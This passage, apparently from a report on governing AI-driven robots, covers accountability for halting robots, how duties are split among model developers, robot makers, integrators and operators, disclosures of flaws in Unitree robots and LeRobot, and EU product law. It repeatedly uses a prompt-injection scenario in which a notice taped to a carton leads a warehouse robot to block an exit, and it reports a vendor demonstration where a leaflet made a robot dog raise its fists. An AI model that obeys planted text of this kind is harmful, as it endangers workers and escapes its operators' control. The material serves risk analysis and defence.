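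A committee's effectiveness also depends on who sits on it. Only 11% of technology leaders surveyed by Deloitte regarded legal, compliance and risk staff as critical to achieving their objectives, though these staff are the most likely to know whom the company has to tell after an incident.

To keep shared work from being neglected, Deloitte recommends that every significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and an owner for risk oversight, with one person accountable for the outcome. It also recommends recording who can approve deployment, who can pause the system, and whom to consult or inform. In the warehouse, the business owner might be the site manager, the technical owner the head of automation, and the risk owner the CISO. The accountable person would presumably be the site manager, who controls the building and the shifts. She would rely on two specialists whose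 work she can't check herself, just as she relies on specialists for the fire alarms and forklifts.

### Who may stop the robot

Halting AI systems is one of the weaker points in ISACA's results. After a security incident, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could stop an AI system, while 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, according to ISACA's later commentary. Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had such a process, according to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find*. Among the 681 European respondents, 59% did not know how quickly they could halt a system and 21% could do it within half an hour, according to Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential*.

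These answers show only what the respondents knew, and their organisations may be able to do more. An auditor or privacy specialist might not know how quickly operations staff could shut down an AI system. The poll also covered AI of every kind, and a chatbot built into dozens of office programs may be harder to stop than a machine with an emergency stop button.

Even so, a robot can do harm in less than an hour. If the warehouse robot moves one carton a minute and 20 cartons block the exit, the exit is unusable after 20 minutes. A company that took the full hour to stop the robot would have 60 cartons in front of the door, yet it would still belong to the better-prepared third of ISACA's respondents.

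Anyone standing nearby can normally press the emergency stop without asking permission. This works when a person can see the danger, such as an arm swinging towards a colleague. It works less well when a robot is stacking cartons in a slightly odd place, because a passer-by may assume that someone has changed the layout. At night or on a Sunday, there may be nobody nearby to press the stop.

An emergency stop also halts only the machines it is wired to. If the same model runs thirty robots, somebody has to decide whether to halt them all, return to the previous version of the model, or cut the connection to the supplier's server. The person able to take each step may lack the information or authority to decide on it. A shift supervisor can pause the fleet, but the company judges her by how many parcels leave the building, and she may not want to halt a night's work over one misplaced stack.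 A security analyst may know of a similar attack elsewhere, but can't tell whether a sudden stop is safe. The model's supplier may be able to disable it remotely without knowing what the robots are carrying.

Deloitte recommends deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval and which events should trigger a pause automatically. A rule for a robot also has to specify what "stop" means. Cutting the power is right if the robot's arm is about to hit someone. If the robot is suspected of following the wrong instructions, it may be better for it to lower its load, move clear of people and wait. The rule should state how much suspicion is enough to stop the robot, since proof will usually come too late. It should also protect whoever orders the stop, because a supervisor who gets into trouble for one false alarm will hesitate next time.

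Having a person approve each action is not a realistic alternative for robots, although many companies rely on it for office AI. Some 36% of ISACA's respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions before the system carries them out. A supervisor can approve the job of moving 400 cartons, but she can't approve several movements a second, and the attack alters the movements after she has approved the job.

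Someone also needs to own the decision to restart the robot. A supervisor would naturally clear the exit, throw the notice away and get the robot working again. That would destroy the best evidence and leave the model as easy to fool as before. A security investigator would want the notice and the camera images, and an AI engineer would want to run those images through the model again. Both might want the robot to stay off for longer than the supervisor thinks reasonable. If the company has not decided who has the final say, whoever is on site will probably make the decision.

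### The warehouse, task by task

The table below applies this to the notice on the carton. The entries are illustrative and assume that each group does only its usual work. "Accountable" means the one person or group that must answer for whether the task is done properly.

| Task | Shift supervisor | Safety engineers | Cybersecurity team | AI team | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a model update | Agrees a time for the installation | Review it only if hardware or limits change | Checks who produced the file | Tests whether the robot still completes its work | AI team for performance; nobody for safety in this building |
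| Test camera inputs with misleading text or objects | No part | Test the scanners and stops | Tests logins and the network | Tests whether the robot recognises cartons | Nobody |
| Order a stop | Stops one robot | Stop a robot with a mechanical fault | Can disconnect robots from the network | Can ask the supplier to withdraw the model | Supervisor for one robot; nobody for the fleet |
| Classify the incident | Notes a blocked exit | Record a near miss if they hear of it | Closes the case because there was no intrusion | Logs a model error | Nobody |
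| Notify others | Tells the site manager | Report injuries | Reports data breaches | Sends the error to the supplier | Nobody, unless someone is hurt or data is lost |

In this company, every group has done its usual job, but nobody has tested how the robot responds when its camera sees a false instruction. That test is missing because each group already tests something that sounds similar. The safety engineers test their scanners, which are also sensors, the cybersecurity team tries to break into systems, and the AI team shows the robot thousands of pictures. If a manager asked whether they had tested the robot's inputs, all three groups could truthfully say yes.

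The gap in the update row is harder to notice because the update does get approved. The AI team finds that the new version moves more cartons per hour, and the cybersecurity team confirms that the file came from the supplier. Neither check would show that the new version reads printed text better than the old one, which may make it both more useful and easier to misdirect. A safety engineer might have asked about that, but she reviews only changes to the machine.

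How an incident is classified determines who hears about the attack. This one leaves up to four records: a blocked exit, perhaps a near miss, a closed security case and a model error. Each is accurate, but none contains the word "attack". The supplier receives a report that its model misplaced some cartons, which it may reasonably rank below a dozen other errors. The operators of other warehouses with the same model hear nothing, so whoever wrote the notice can use it again at the next site.

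Naming one accountable person for each row would take little effort, although the camera test would also require some new skills. The arrangement may still fail during a real incident. Deloitte recommends regular rehearsals of events such as a compromised model or a prompt injection. The warehouse could run one with just a sheet of paper, by taping a notice to a carton asking robots to put the next ten cartons in a marked, harmless corner. If a robot obeys, the site manager can time how long somebody takes to order a stop and check which of the four records the incident ends up in.

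## How is responsibility split between model developer, robot maker, integrator and operator?

Even if the company that runs the warehouse names one accountable person for every task, it may be unable to do some of the work, because other companies supplied the model, the robot and perhaps the installation. Four kinds of company typically share the work. A model developer trains the robot foundation model. A robot maker builds the machine and its firmware (the software built into it), and often runs a cloud service and a phone app. An integrator combines the robot and software into a working installation at the workplace, and an operator runs it day to day.

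One organization can fill several of these roles. For example, a university that orders a humanoid robot online and sets it up itself is both integrator and operator.

The chain can also be longer, because a robot's model may build on another company's language model. Other suppliers are even less visible to the robot's owner. When researchers reported a way to break into the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside cloud service the robot used, according to TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*.

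### What each company can see, change and test

The table below covers the warehouse robot at each step from model developer to operator. The entries are inferences from what such companies normally do, and a contract can change any of them.

| Company | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data and the model's internal activity; camera images only if customers send them | The model itself | Many simulated and laboratory scenes, but not this warehouse |
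| Robot maker | The design of the machine, and fault reports from all its customers | Firmware, speed and force limits, cloud service; sometimes extra training for the model | Whether the robot resists break-ins and stops properly |
| Integrator | The building and the work, during installation | Position of the robot, extra sensors, forbidden zones, links to other systems | The finished installation, usually before handover |
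| Operator | Everything that happens in the building | Instructions, staff access, the local network | Everyday behaviour, without access to the model's internals |

After the attack with the taped notice, each company can investigate only part of the incident until they share what they know. The operator has the notice and knows what the door is for. The integrator has the floor plan and could mark off the area around the exit. The robot maker knows which other customers run the same robot. The developer has the model's parameters, which an investigator would need to find out why the model treated words on a carton as an instruction.

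### Why the developer does not know the building

Training a model is expensive, so a developer spreads the cost by supplying the same model to many customers. One warehouse's data would be a tiny share of a training set like OpenVLA's, and the developer doesn't need to send anyone there. The warehouse staff know about the exit, but they can't retrain the model because they lack the data, the computers and, if the model is closed, its parameters.

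A change to the model also affects everyone who uses it. If the developer trains it to ignore all printed words, the taped notice no longer works, but another customer's robots stop turning cartons to match their "this way up" labels. The developer could instead give each customer a small set of extra parameters, like the ones Al Nahian and colleagues tampered with, but someone would then have to retest every customer's set whenever the underlying model changed.

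Developers would learn more about workplaces if robots sent their camera images back, but security advisers tell operators to be suspicious of such traffic. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* cites research finding that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor data to outside servers every 300 seconds without the operator's knowledge. The company, which sells threat intelligence, recommends watching for data that robots send abroad. An operator who blocks all of this traffic keeps the layout of its building private, but also withholds images that could help developers explain an incident. Before signing a contract, the parties could agree that the operator may release selected images after an incident.

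The integrator comes closest to knowing both the robot and the building, but it usually tests before handover. If the developer retrains the model a month later, the integrator's test results apply only to the old behaviour. Unless the contract pays for the integrator to return and retest, the operator is running a combination of model, robot and building that nobody has tested.

### Who has to make sure the robot is safe to use?

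*Robot cybersecurity, a review* reports a 2020 poll at the European Robotics Forum on who is responsible for cyber-incidents. Robot makers and integrators each received 43% of the votes, and end users received the remaining 14%. Seven people voting three, three and one would produce the same percentages, so the poll may reflect very few opinions.

Practical advice gives the operator more to do. Recorded Future assigns each of its main precautions to people who would normally work for the robots' buyer. The board or the CISO analyses the risks before the robots arrive, a network security team watches their traffic, and an operations manager plans how to remove them in an emergency. Engineers or security auditors check that the design is secure and that the robots have no "hard-coded keys", which are built-in passwords that an attacker can extract from one robot and use on others.

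This makes sense because a buyer can refuse to buy, and bears the consequences if it goes ahead. But few buyers could carry out the last check. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months studying the G1 before he could take it over completely. A warehouse company can ask the maker about built-in keys and get the answer in writing, but it will seldom be able to verify it.

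Free software leaves even more responsibility to the user. LeRobot, a robot learning toolkit from the AI company Hugging Face, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the code "as is" and makes users responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. This is reasonable for contributors, who cannot know whether their code will control a toy arm or a forklift. A robot maker that builds such code into a product takes on this responsibility, and its customers may not know about it.

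Mayoral-Vilches, who founded Alias Robotics, argues that robot makers lack accountability for security and so shift the burden to end users. His company stands to benefit from this view. Reported flaws are better evidence of who takes responsibility, because they show which company acted after someone found a problem.

### How Unitree handled a report in 2025

Unitree sells robot dogs and humanoids at prices that individuals and universities can afford. Andreas Makris, a security researcher who found the Go1 flaw with a colleague, told Axios (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025) that they could not tell whether Unitree had intended a backdoor or whether the flaw came from "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

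Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov then found a more serious flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a robot on their Wi-Fi. A nearby attacker could take complete control of the robot, which could then take over others within range without anyone's help. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the security research group AHA!, states that the flaw affected every Go2 and B2 robot dog and every G1 and H1 humanoid with current firmware.

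The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. BeyondMachines reports that they tried LinkedIn, the code-sharing site GitHub and numerous email addresses. According to AHA!, Unitree indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the company stopped answering that month. Makris published some of the technical details in July, and the researchers released the rest on 20 September, 129 days after their first message.

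Unitree then responded on LinkedIn on 29 September, saying it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them to customers soon. AHA! checked recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not fix the flaw it had catalogued. AHA!'s timeline ends on that date, 146 days after the first contact.

Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers had also tried to warn an operator, Nottinghamshire Police in the UK, who were testing a Go2, and that the force "ignored us". The police could not have repaired the firmware, but they could have kept the robot away from sensitive places. Mayoral-Vilches, who did not take part in the research, advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, and said they would need to hack the robot to secure it "for real".

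Only the robot maker, Unitree, could repair this flaw properly, and at first the researchers had trouble finding anyone there to tell. Its customers were even harder to reach, because the researchers did not know who most of them were. This was an ordinary software flaw with a known location and did not involve an AI model, so it was much easier to report than a robot's tendency to obey printed notices.

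### Later reports to Unitree

The next known case went better. Laflamme and another researcher bought a Go2 and soon found a way to take it over. Laflamme (2026) recounts in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that they wrote to Unitree's security address on 29 October 2025 and got an answer the next day. By 18 November, Unitree had reproduced both flaws they reported, and the following day it opened an official reporting centre. It released patches on 24 February 2026, 118 days after the first message.

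The case still had problems. In November, somebody passed the researchers' confidential report to people outside Unitree, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X, apparently by mistake. In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. A leak at this stage could therefore have helped an attacker. Laflamme praised Unitree's staff but thought the company needed more of them.

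Unitree will probably leave one of the two flaws unfixed in the education version of the Go2. Laflamme attributes this to "the nature and requirements of that offering". Buyers of education models often want to reprogram the robot, and some of the openness that allows this may also help an attacker. A laboratory that buys one therefore takes on security work that Unitree does for other customers.

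In 2026 Laflamme reported further flaws, this time in the G1. One was in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Paganini reports that Unitree fixed this within about two months and paid a $5,000 reward for the reports. The flaws in the robot's firmware took longer to fix, and owners had no confirmed update when Laflamme published on 27 August, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) notes that Laflamme has not checked this fix.

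### A flaw in shared robot-learning software

VPNCentral's *Hugging Face LeRobot flaw enables unauthenticated remote code execution* describes a flaw in a part of LeRobot that connects a robot to its model. The robot can send its camera images and other readings to a server, which runs the model and sends back movement commands. The programs on both sides accepted data from other computers on the network without checking who had sent it, so an attacker could run their own software on either side.

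The flaw became public on 27 February 2026, according to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), but OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) shows that the record appeared only on 23 April. A company that followed Recorded Future's advice to track published vulnerabilities could therefore have missed the flaw for 55 days. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck published a demonstration, according to Doolpa (2026). There was still no patch on 28 April, according to OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026), and VPNCentral reports that the developers planned one for version 0.6.0.

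Unitree can in principle send an update to its robots, but Hugging Face does not run the robots that use its LeRobot software. LeRobot has nearly 24,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub (The Hacker News, 2026), which shows wide interest but not how many robots use the software or who owns them. After Hugging Face releases a fix, each laboratory or company has to notice it, install it and check that its robot still works. If a robot maker has copied the code into its own product, the operator must also wait for the maker to add the fix to that product.

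### Do robot makers still take years?

The claim that robot makers are slow to repair security flaws comes largely from *Robot cybersecurity, a review*, which used records up to 2021. ABB, a Swiss-Swedish manufacturer, took an average of more than four years (about 1,500 days) to repair a flaw after disclosure, although its fastest repair took 14 days. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) and Universal Robots, which make collaborative robots, had not repaired any of the publicly recorded flaws in their robots, some of which were more than a year old.

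An average is a poor summary of repair times. If a company repaired half its flaws in 30 days and the other half in 2,970, the average would be 1,500 days, but no customer would have waited about that long for a repair. Flaws that nobody repairs have no repair time, so a company could improve its average by fixing one flaw quickly and ignoring the rest.

The review also counts unpublished flaws, which Alias Robotics supplied. These made up 125 of the 140 flaws for MiR but 15 of the 76 for ABB. The review treats a high share of unpublished flaws as a sign that a manufacturer cooperates poorly with researchers, but a high share could equally reflect which findings Alias Robotics chose to publish.

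In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which is linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 127 of the 255 robot records, or 49.8%, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. These figures don't show how long the fixes took. Record-keeping may explain some of the gap, because much AI software is public and anyone can see when a developer corrects it, whereas a robot maker may update its firmware without saying which flaw it fixed. The operator then can't tell whether an update helps.

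The individual cases vary just as much. The table adds two from Modern Robotics & A.I.: Shark's robot vacuums, and the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use.

| Flaw | Who could repair it, and where | What the operator had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree, Bluetooth set-up (2025) | Unitree, in firmware | Isolate the robot and wait | AHA! found it unrepaired 146 days after first contact |
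| Unitree Go2 (2025–26) | Unitree, in firmware | Install the update | Patches after 118 days; one flaw likely to stay in the education version |
| Unitree G1, secret keys (2026) | Unitree, on its own servers | Nothing | Repaired within about two months |
| Shark vacuums (2026) | SharkNinja, in its cloud service | Nothing | Repaired by 20 July 2026 |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 (2026) | Ghost Robotics, in its control software | Keep outsiders off the robot's network | No solution reported |
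| LeRobot (2026) | Hugging Face, in shared code | Keep the software off open networks, then update it | No patch 60 days after the flaw became public |

Some makers now repair some flaws within months, so it is no longer fair to say that repairs generally take years. The change at Unitree is real, but it followed public embarrassment and concerns one company. The evidence is also skewed towards robots that researchers can afford. IEEE Spectrum reports that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and cheap. Boston Dynamics' *Vulnerability Reporting* allows researchers to disrupt only products they own. That rule is fair for a machine that can injure people, but it limits independent testing of expensive robots to those who can buy one. A robot may therefore have no published flaws only because fewer people have looked for them.

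Repairs on the maker's own servers were the easiest for operators because they reached every customer without anyone installing anything. A developer whose VLA model runs in the cloud could replace the model just as quickly. But unlike a correction to an ownership check, a retrained model may change how robots move at every site the same night, before any integrator or operator has tested it.

### Why a flaw in behaviour is hard to report

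VicOne, a security company that helped build the new database, has demonstrated something close to the notice on the carton. Its researchers trained a VLA model to make a robot dog raise its fists at a picture of a boxer and form a heart at a picture of a smiling woman. At a security conference in Taiwan, they placed a conference leaflet with enlarged words about combat and hostility in front of the woman's picture, and the robot raised its fists, the Taiwanese news site iThome (2026) reports. This was a vendor's stage demonstration on a robot it had trained itself, and the report gives no success rate. Still, a buyer who saw a product do this would want to report it, even though nobody had broken into the robot.

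Robot makers have built their reporting procedures for software bugs. The humanoid makers Agibot (*Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*) and UBTECH (*Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*) ask for the affected product and its version, and UBTECH also asks for any information that helps reproduce the problem. ECOVACS (2024), which makes robot vacuums, handles reports in five steps: "Receive – Assess – Remediate – Release – Disclose". A report about the leaflet would be hard to handle at each step.

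The report has to reach the right company. The buyer knows the robot's model number and perhaps its firmware version, but may not know which AI model it runs, when that model was last retrained, or whose language model it is based on. The robot maker might forward the report to the developer, who might find that the general model ignores the leaflet and that the fault appeared only after the maker's extra training.

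Assessing the flaw means reproducing it and judging how serious it is. The effect may depend on lighting, camera angle, the size of the lettering and whatever else is in view, so the developer could try the same leaflet and see nothing wrong. Severity scores don't help much. AHA! gave its Unitree flaw 7.3 out of 10 and warned that hijacked robots could endanger lives, but the formula it used counts only effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A leaflet judged to have none of these effects would score zero, even if it made the robot punch someone.

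The remedy is harder still. A programmer can often find the line that skips a password check and correct it. A model's response to the leaflet comes from millions or billions of parameters together, so there may be no single faulty line. The developer can retrain the model, but only repeated trials can show whether that worked. Let *p* be the chance that the retrained robot still obeys the leaflet in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

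(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5%, a common threshold in statistics, gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 100 trials without a failure, the robot might still obey the notice about 3% of the time. At that rate, if an attacker taped the notice to all 400 cartons in a night's work, the robot would put about 12 of them in front of the exit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, or 50 hours at one a minute, and the result holds only for that wording of the notice.

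Several companies may also each have a partial remedy. The developer can retrain the model, the robot maker can add a check on its plans, the integrator can mark off the exit, and the operator can inspect cartons as they arrive. Each company can argue that another's remedy would be cheaper or more effective. Reporting systems for software normally assign a flaw to one vendor; MITRE's record for LeRobot, for example, lists Hugging Face. The leaflet flaw could need several vendors, and a company may fear that accepting the entry also means accepting the blame.

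A model developer that releases a retrained model is asking the robot maker, integrator and operator to test it again. An operator may reasonably refuse an update that stops the robot from following instructions printed on leaflets but makes it drop more cartons. Some sites would therefore keep the old model for months while others moved to the new one.

This makes disclosure riskier. When a maker publishes the details of a software flaw it has patched, owners learn why they should update. But publishing the leaflet's wording gives the attack itself to anyone with a printer, and it may still work on old models and occasionally on the new one. A developer has good reason to keep the wording secret, but then the integrators and operators who know where a misdirected robot could do the most harm cannot test for it.

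## What do laws and standards require, and of whom?

The model developer, robot maker, integrator and operator can divide security work by contract, but EU product law assigns most of it to whichever of them counts as the manufacturer. Four EU laws are relevant to an attack on a robot's model. The Machinery Regulation covers the robot as a machine that can injure people, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers it as a product that connects to other devices. The AI Act covers some of the AI systems inside it. The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays if the robot harms someone.

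In the table, a market surveillance authority is the national body that checks products on sale and can order a recall. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Law | What it requires | Who must comply | Who supervises | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Safety functions that withstand tampering | Manufacturer; importers and distributors make checks | Market surveillance authorities | 20 January 2027 |
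| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, security updates, reports of exploited flaws | Manufacturer; importers and distributors make checks | Market surveillance authorities; reports go to national incident response teams and ENISA | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Manufacturer, through the Machinery Regulation | Market surveillance authorities for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |
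| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from a defective product, including software | Manufacturers of the product and of its components; sometimes importers | Courts | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Of these duties, only the CRA's reporting duty already applies in October 2026. A robot sold today still comes under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027.

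A company can count as the manufacturer without having built the robot. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, explains that the CRA's duties also apply to a company that sells a product under its own name or assembles bought-in components into a new one. Robot arms are often sold as "partly completed machinery", without a tool or a specific task. The integrator who turns such an arm into a working installation is the manufacturer of the finished machine.

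The operator can become the manufacturer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the robot, which can be purely digital. A change counts only if the original manufacturer had not planned it and it creates a danger that calls for new protective measures. Monthly retraining announced in the robot maker's manual is planned, so it does not count, but a warehouse that retrains the model on its own initiative may be making a substantial modification.

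### What the Machinery Regulation protects

Two requirements in the European Union's Machinery Regulation concern attackers. The first, "protection against corruption", requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. It also requires that connecting another device to the robot not create a hazardous situation, and that the robot keep evidence of any change to its software. The second requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks.

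Zhu and colleagues describe a transport robot whose default passwords let an attacker replace the safety program. The robot would clearly break these rules if a company sold it in 2027.

It is harder to say whether the requirements cover the notice on the carton. The notice doesn't alter software or connect a device, so the first requirement hardly applies. The second fits better, because taping up the notice is a malicious attempt by a third party, and after so many published experiments a manufacturer can hardly call it unforeseeable. But the attempt must lead to a hazardous situation, and the Regulation defines a danger zone as a space in or around the machine. Cartons in front of an exit become dangerous when there is a fire, perhaps hours after the robot has stopped working. A manufacturer could argue that this is a hazard of the building, though not if the notice had made the arm swing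 at people.

The Regulation also forbids control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" from making a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Blocking an exit is outside the robot's task, even if the robot can reach the exit. However, it is debatable whether this rule covers a VLA model that changes only when somebody installs an update.

Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves. The Regulation makes an exception for self-evolving, machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions, which might include a learned person-detector that stops the arm. These systems have to be assessed by a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to examine products. A VLA model that moves cartons usually does not perform a safety function, since engineers leave safety to conventional scanners and limits. This is sound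 engineering, but it may mean that no outsider has to examine the VLA model, which is the part of the robot that the notice deceives.

The record-keeping rules have a similar gap. A manufacturer must make it possible to log data on safety-related decisions and keep the logs for a year, but only for software that ensures a safety function. The camera images that would show the notice may not be covered. Where the rule does apply, the records are only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so another warehouse investigating the same attack has no right to them.

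### Updates and a contact address under the Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA's requirements continue after the sale. According to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, a manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risks, including those to users' health and safety. It must also exercise due diligence over components from other suppliers, including free software, so a robot maker that builds LeRobot into a product can't pass the whole risk to its customers. The manufacturer also needs a disclosure policy and a contact point where users can reach a person. Such a contact point would have helped the researchers who tried to warn Unitree through LinkedIn and GitHub in 2025.

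Manufacturers have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. PYMNTS, a trade publication, comments that this makes security a line item on every machine sold. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) note that industrial systems often stay in use much longer than five years, so manufacturers have to set the period accordingly.

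Model updates fit these rules poorly. Under the recitals of the European Union's CRA, manufacturers should supply security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible, so that users don't have to accept new functions to get security updates. This may be impossible with a retrained VLA model, because training it to ignore printed instructions can also change how the robot grips and moves. The recitals also exempt industrial settings from automatic updates that could disrupt operations, so an operator can keep the old model while testing the new one.

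Under one recital, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should consider attempts by outsiders to alter a system's "use, behaviour or performance", including poisoned training data and adversarial attacks. This comes close to describing the notice, but the recital applies to the warehouse robot only if the robot's model counts as high-risk.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against outsiders who try to change their behaviour, for example with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Under the original plan, a robot with such a system would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

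The EU changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later. The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

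EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without abolishing them, and that the result depends on the contents of the delegated act. A manufacturer now designing a robot for sale in late 2028 therefore knows what the rules will cover but not how they will be worded.

The Omnibus requires the delegated act for machinery to reflect the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, as well as those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It leaves out two articles that matter for a robot with several suppliers. One is Article 25, which obliges whoever supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical access the supplier will give. The Omnibus leaves this rule out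 even though it adds fines for breaking it. The other is Article 26, which gives duties such as monitoring to the organisations that use high-risk systems. The Commission might include something similar anyway. Unless it does, a robot maker that needs to know why a model obeyed a notice will have to rely on its contract with the developer.

Even the listed requirements may not apply to some AI-driven robots. AI in machinery counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component (or itself the product) and the product requires third-party assessment. Under the Omnibus, an AI system used only for automation or convenience is not normally a safety component, but it becomes one if its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that controls a heavy robot arm could well be a safety component.

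The second condition may not be met. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body only for certain categories, and the relevant one covers learned systems that ensure safety functions, so a robot with conventional safety functions may not need a notified body. Its VLA model would then not be high-risk by this route, and neither Article 15 nor its future equivalent would apply. This is an inference from reading the two laws together, and an authority could interpret "ensuring safety functions" more broadly. On the narrower reading, the EU's most specific rule against deceiving an AI model would apply to the person-detector but not to the model that decides where the cartons go.

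The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties, which the Commission supervises. For most of these models, the duties mainly concern documentation and copyright. Only developers of the most powerful models have duties on cybersecurity and serious incidents, and a robot model the size of OpenVLA would be far below the usual threshold for those duties.

### Does compliance with one law count for another?

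Compliance with one law sometimes counts towards another, but less often for robots than for other products with AI. The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk system which meets the CRA's conditions also meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The system must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements separately, and many people would call a robot's confusion over a printed notice a failure of robustness. Machinery now gains little from this overlap, because Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. The delegated act may or may not restore the benefit.

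A connected robot has to satisfy both the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the Machinery Regulation, and compliance with one is not automatically recognised as compliance with the other. According to the CRA's recitals, the two laws overlap on protection against corruption and on control systems, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap, for instance by following a standard that covers both. A certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme counts towards these two machinery requirements to the extent that it covers them. The manufacturer must also combine its declarations of conformity under the different laws in a single document, which reduces paperwork but does not reduce testing.

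A European standard becomes "harmonised" when the EU publishes a reference to it. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards for AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until they do, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

If a machine meets every requirement but still endangers people, the Machinery Regulation lets a member state order changes or a recall. A court can also find a compliant robot defective.

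### Who pays after an injury

The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers the cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. The manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, or from the lack of updates needed to keep the product safe.

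This is the law that most clearly applies to the model developer. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole robot, and a model can be a component. An attack by a third party does not reduce their liability if a defect in the product contributed to the harm.

Suppose a worker is injured in a fire because a robot following printed instructions had blocked the exit with cartons. She could sue the robot maker, the developer or both, and argue that a robot that obeys any sheet of paper is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The defendants might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is weak for printed instructions because researchers have published so much about prompt injection. Where there is no harmonised standard to follow, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises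 machine makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and also to consider the state of science and technology because of the liability risk.

But the warehouse company can't use the Directive to recover the cost of a lost night's work, and if nobody is hurt, there may be no claim under it.

### More than thirty standards

Laws like these require results, such as "adequately protected", and leave the methods to standards. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* counts over 30 safety and cybersecurity standards that govern physical AI. It calls them a patchwork, says most were designed for predictable systems without AI, and says overlapping EU laws often lack "a common technical map". The article expresses its author's view, not the Forum's, and does not list the standards. The count includes standards for cars and medical devices, so fewer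 than 30 apply to a maker of warehouse robots. Many standards need not be a problem if each covers a different part of the robot.

ISO 10218:2025 is the main standard for industrial robots. Its first part is for robot makers and its second is for integrators. The 2025 revision added cybersecurity, but only to the extent that it affects robot safety. Engineers must now consider whether someone could reach the safety controller through the network, which the first edition in 1992 did not require. The standard does not include a test of whether a learned model can be misled through its camera.

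IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems and divides the work more finely than the EU laws do. It has separate parts for companies that make components, those that integrate them and those that run the plant, so operators have duties too. Its security level 1 means protection against casual or accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attack by simple means, and levels 3 and 4 against increasingly skilled and well-funded attackers.

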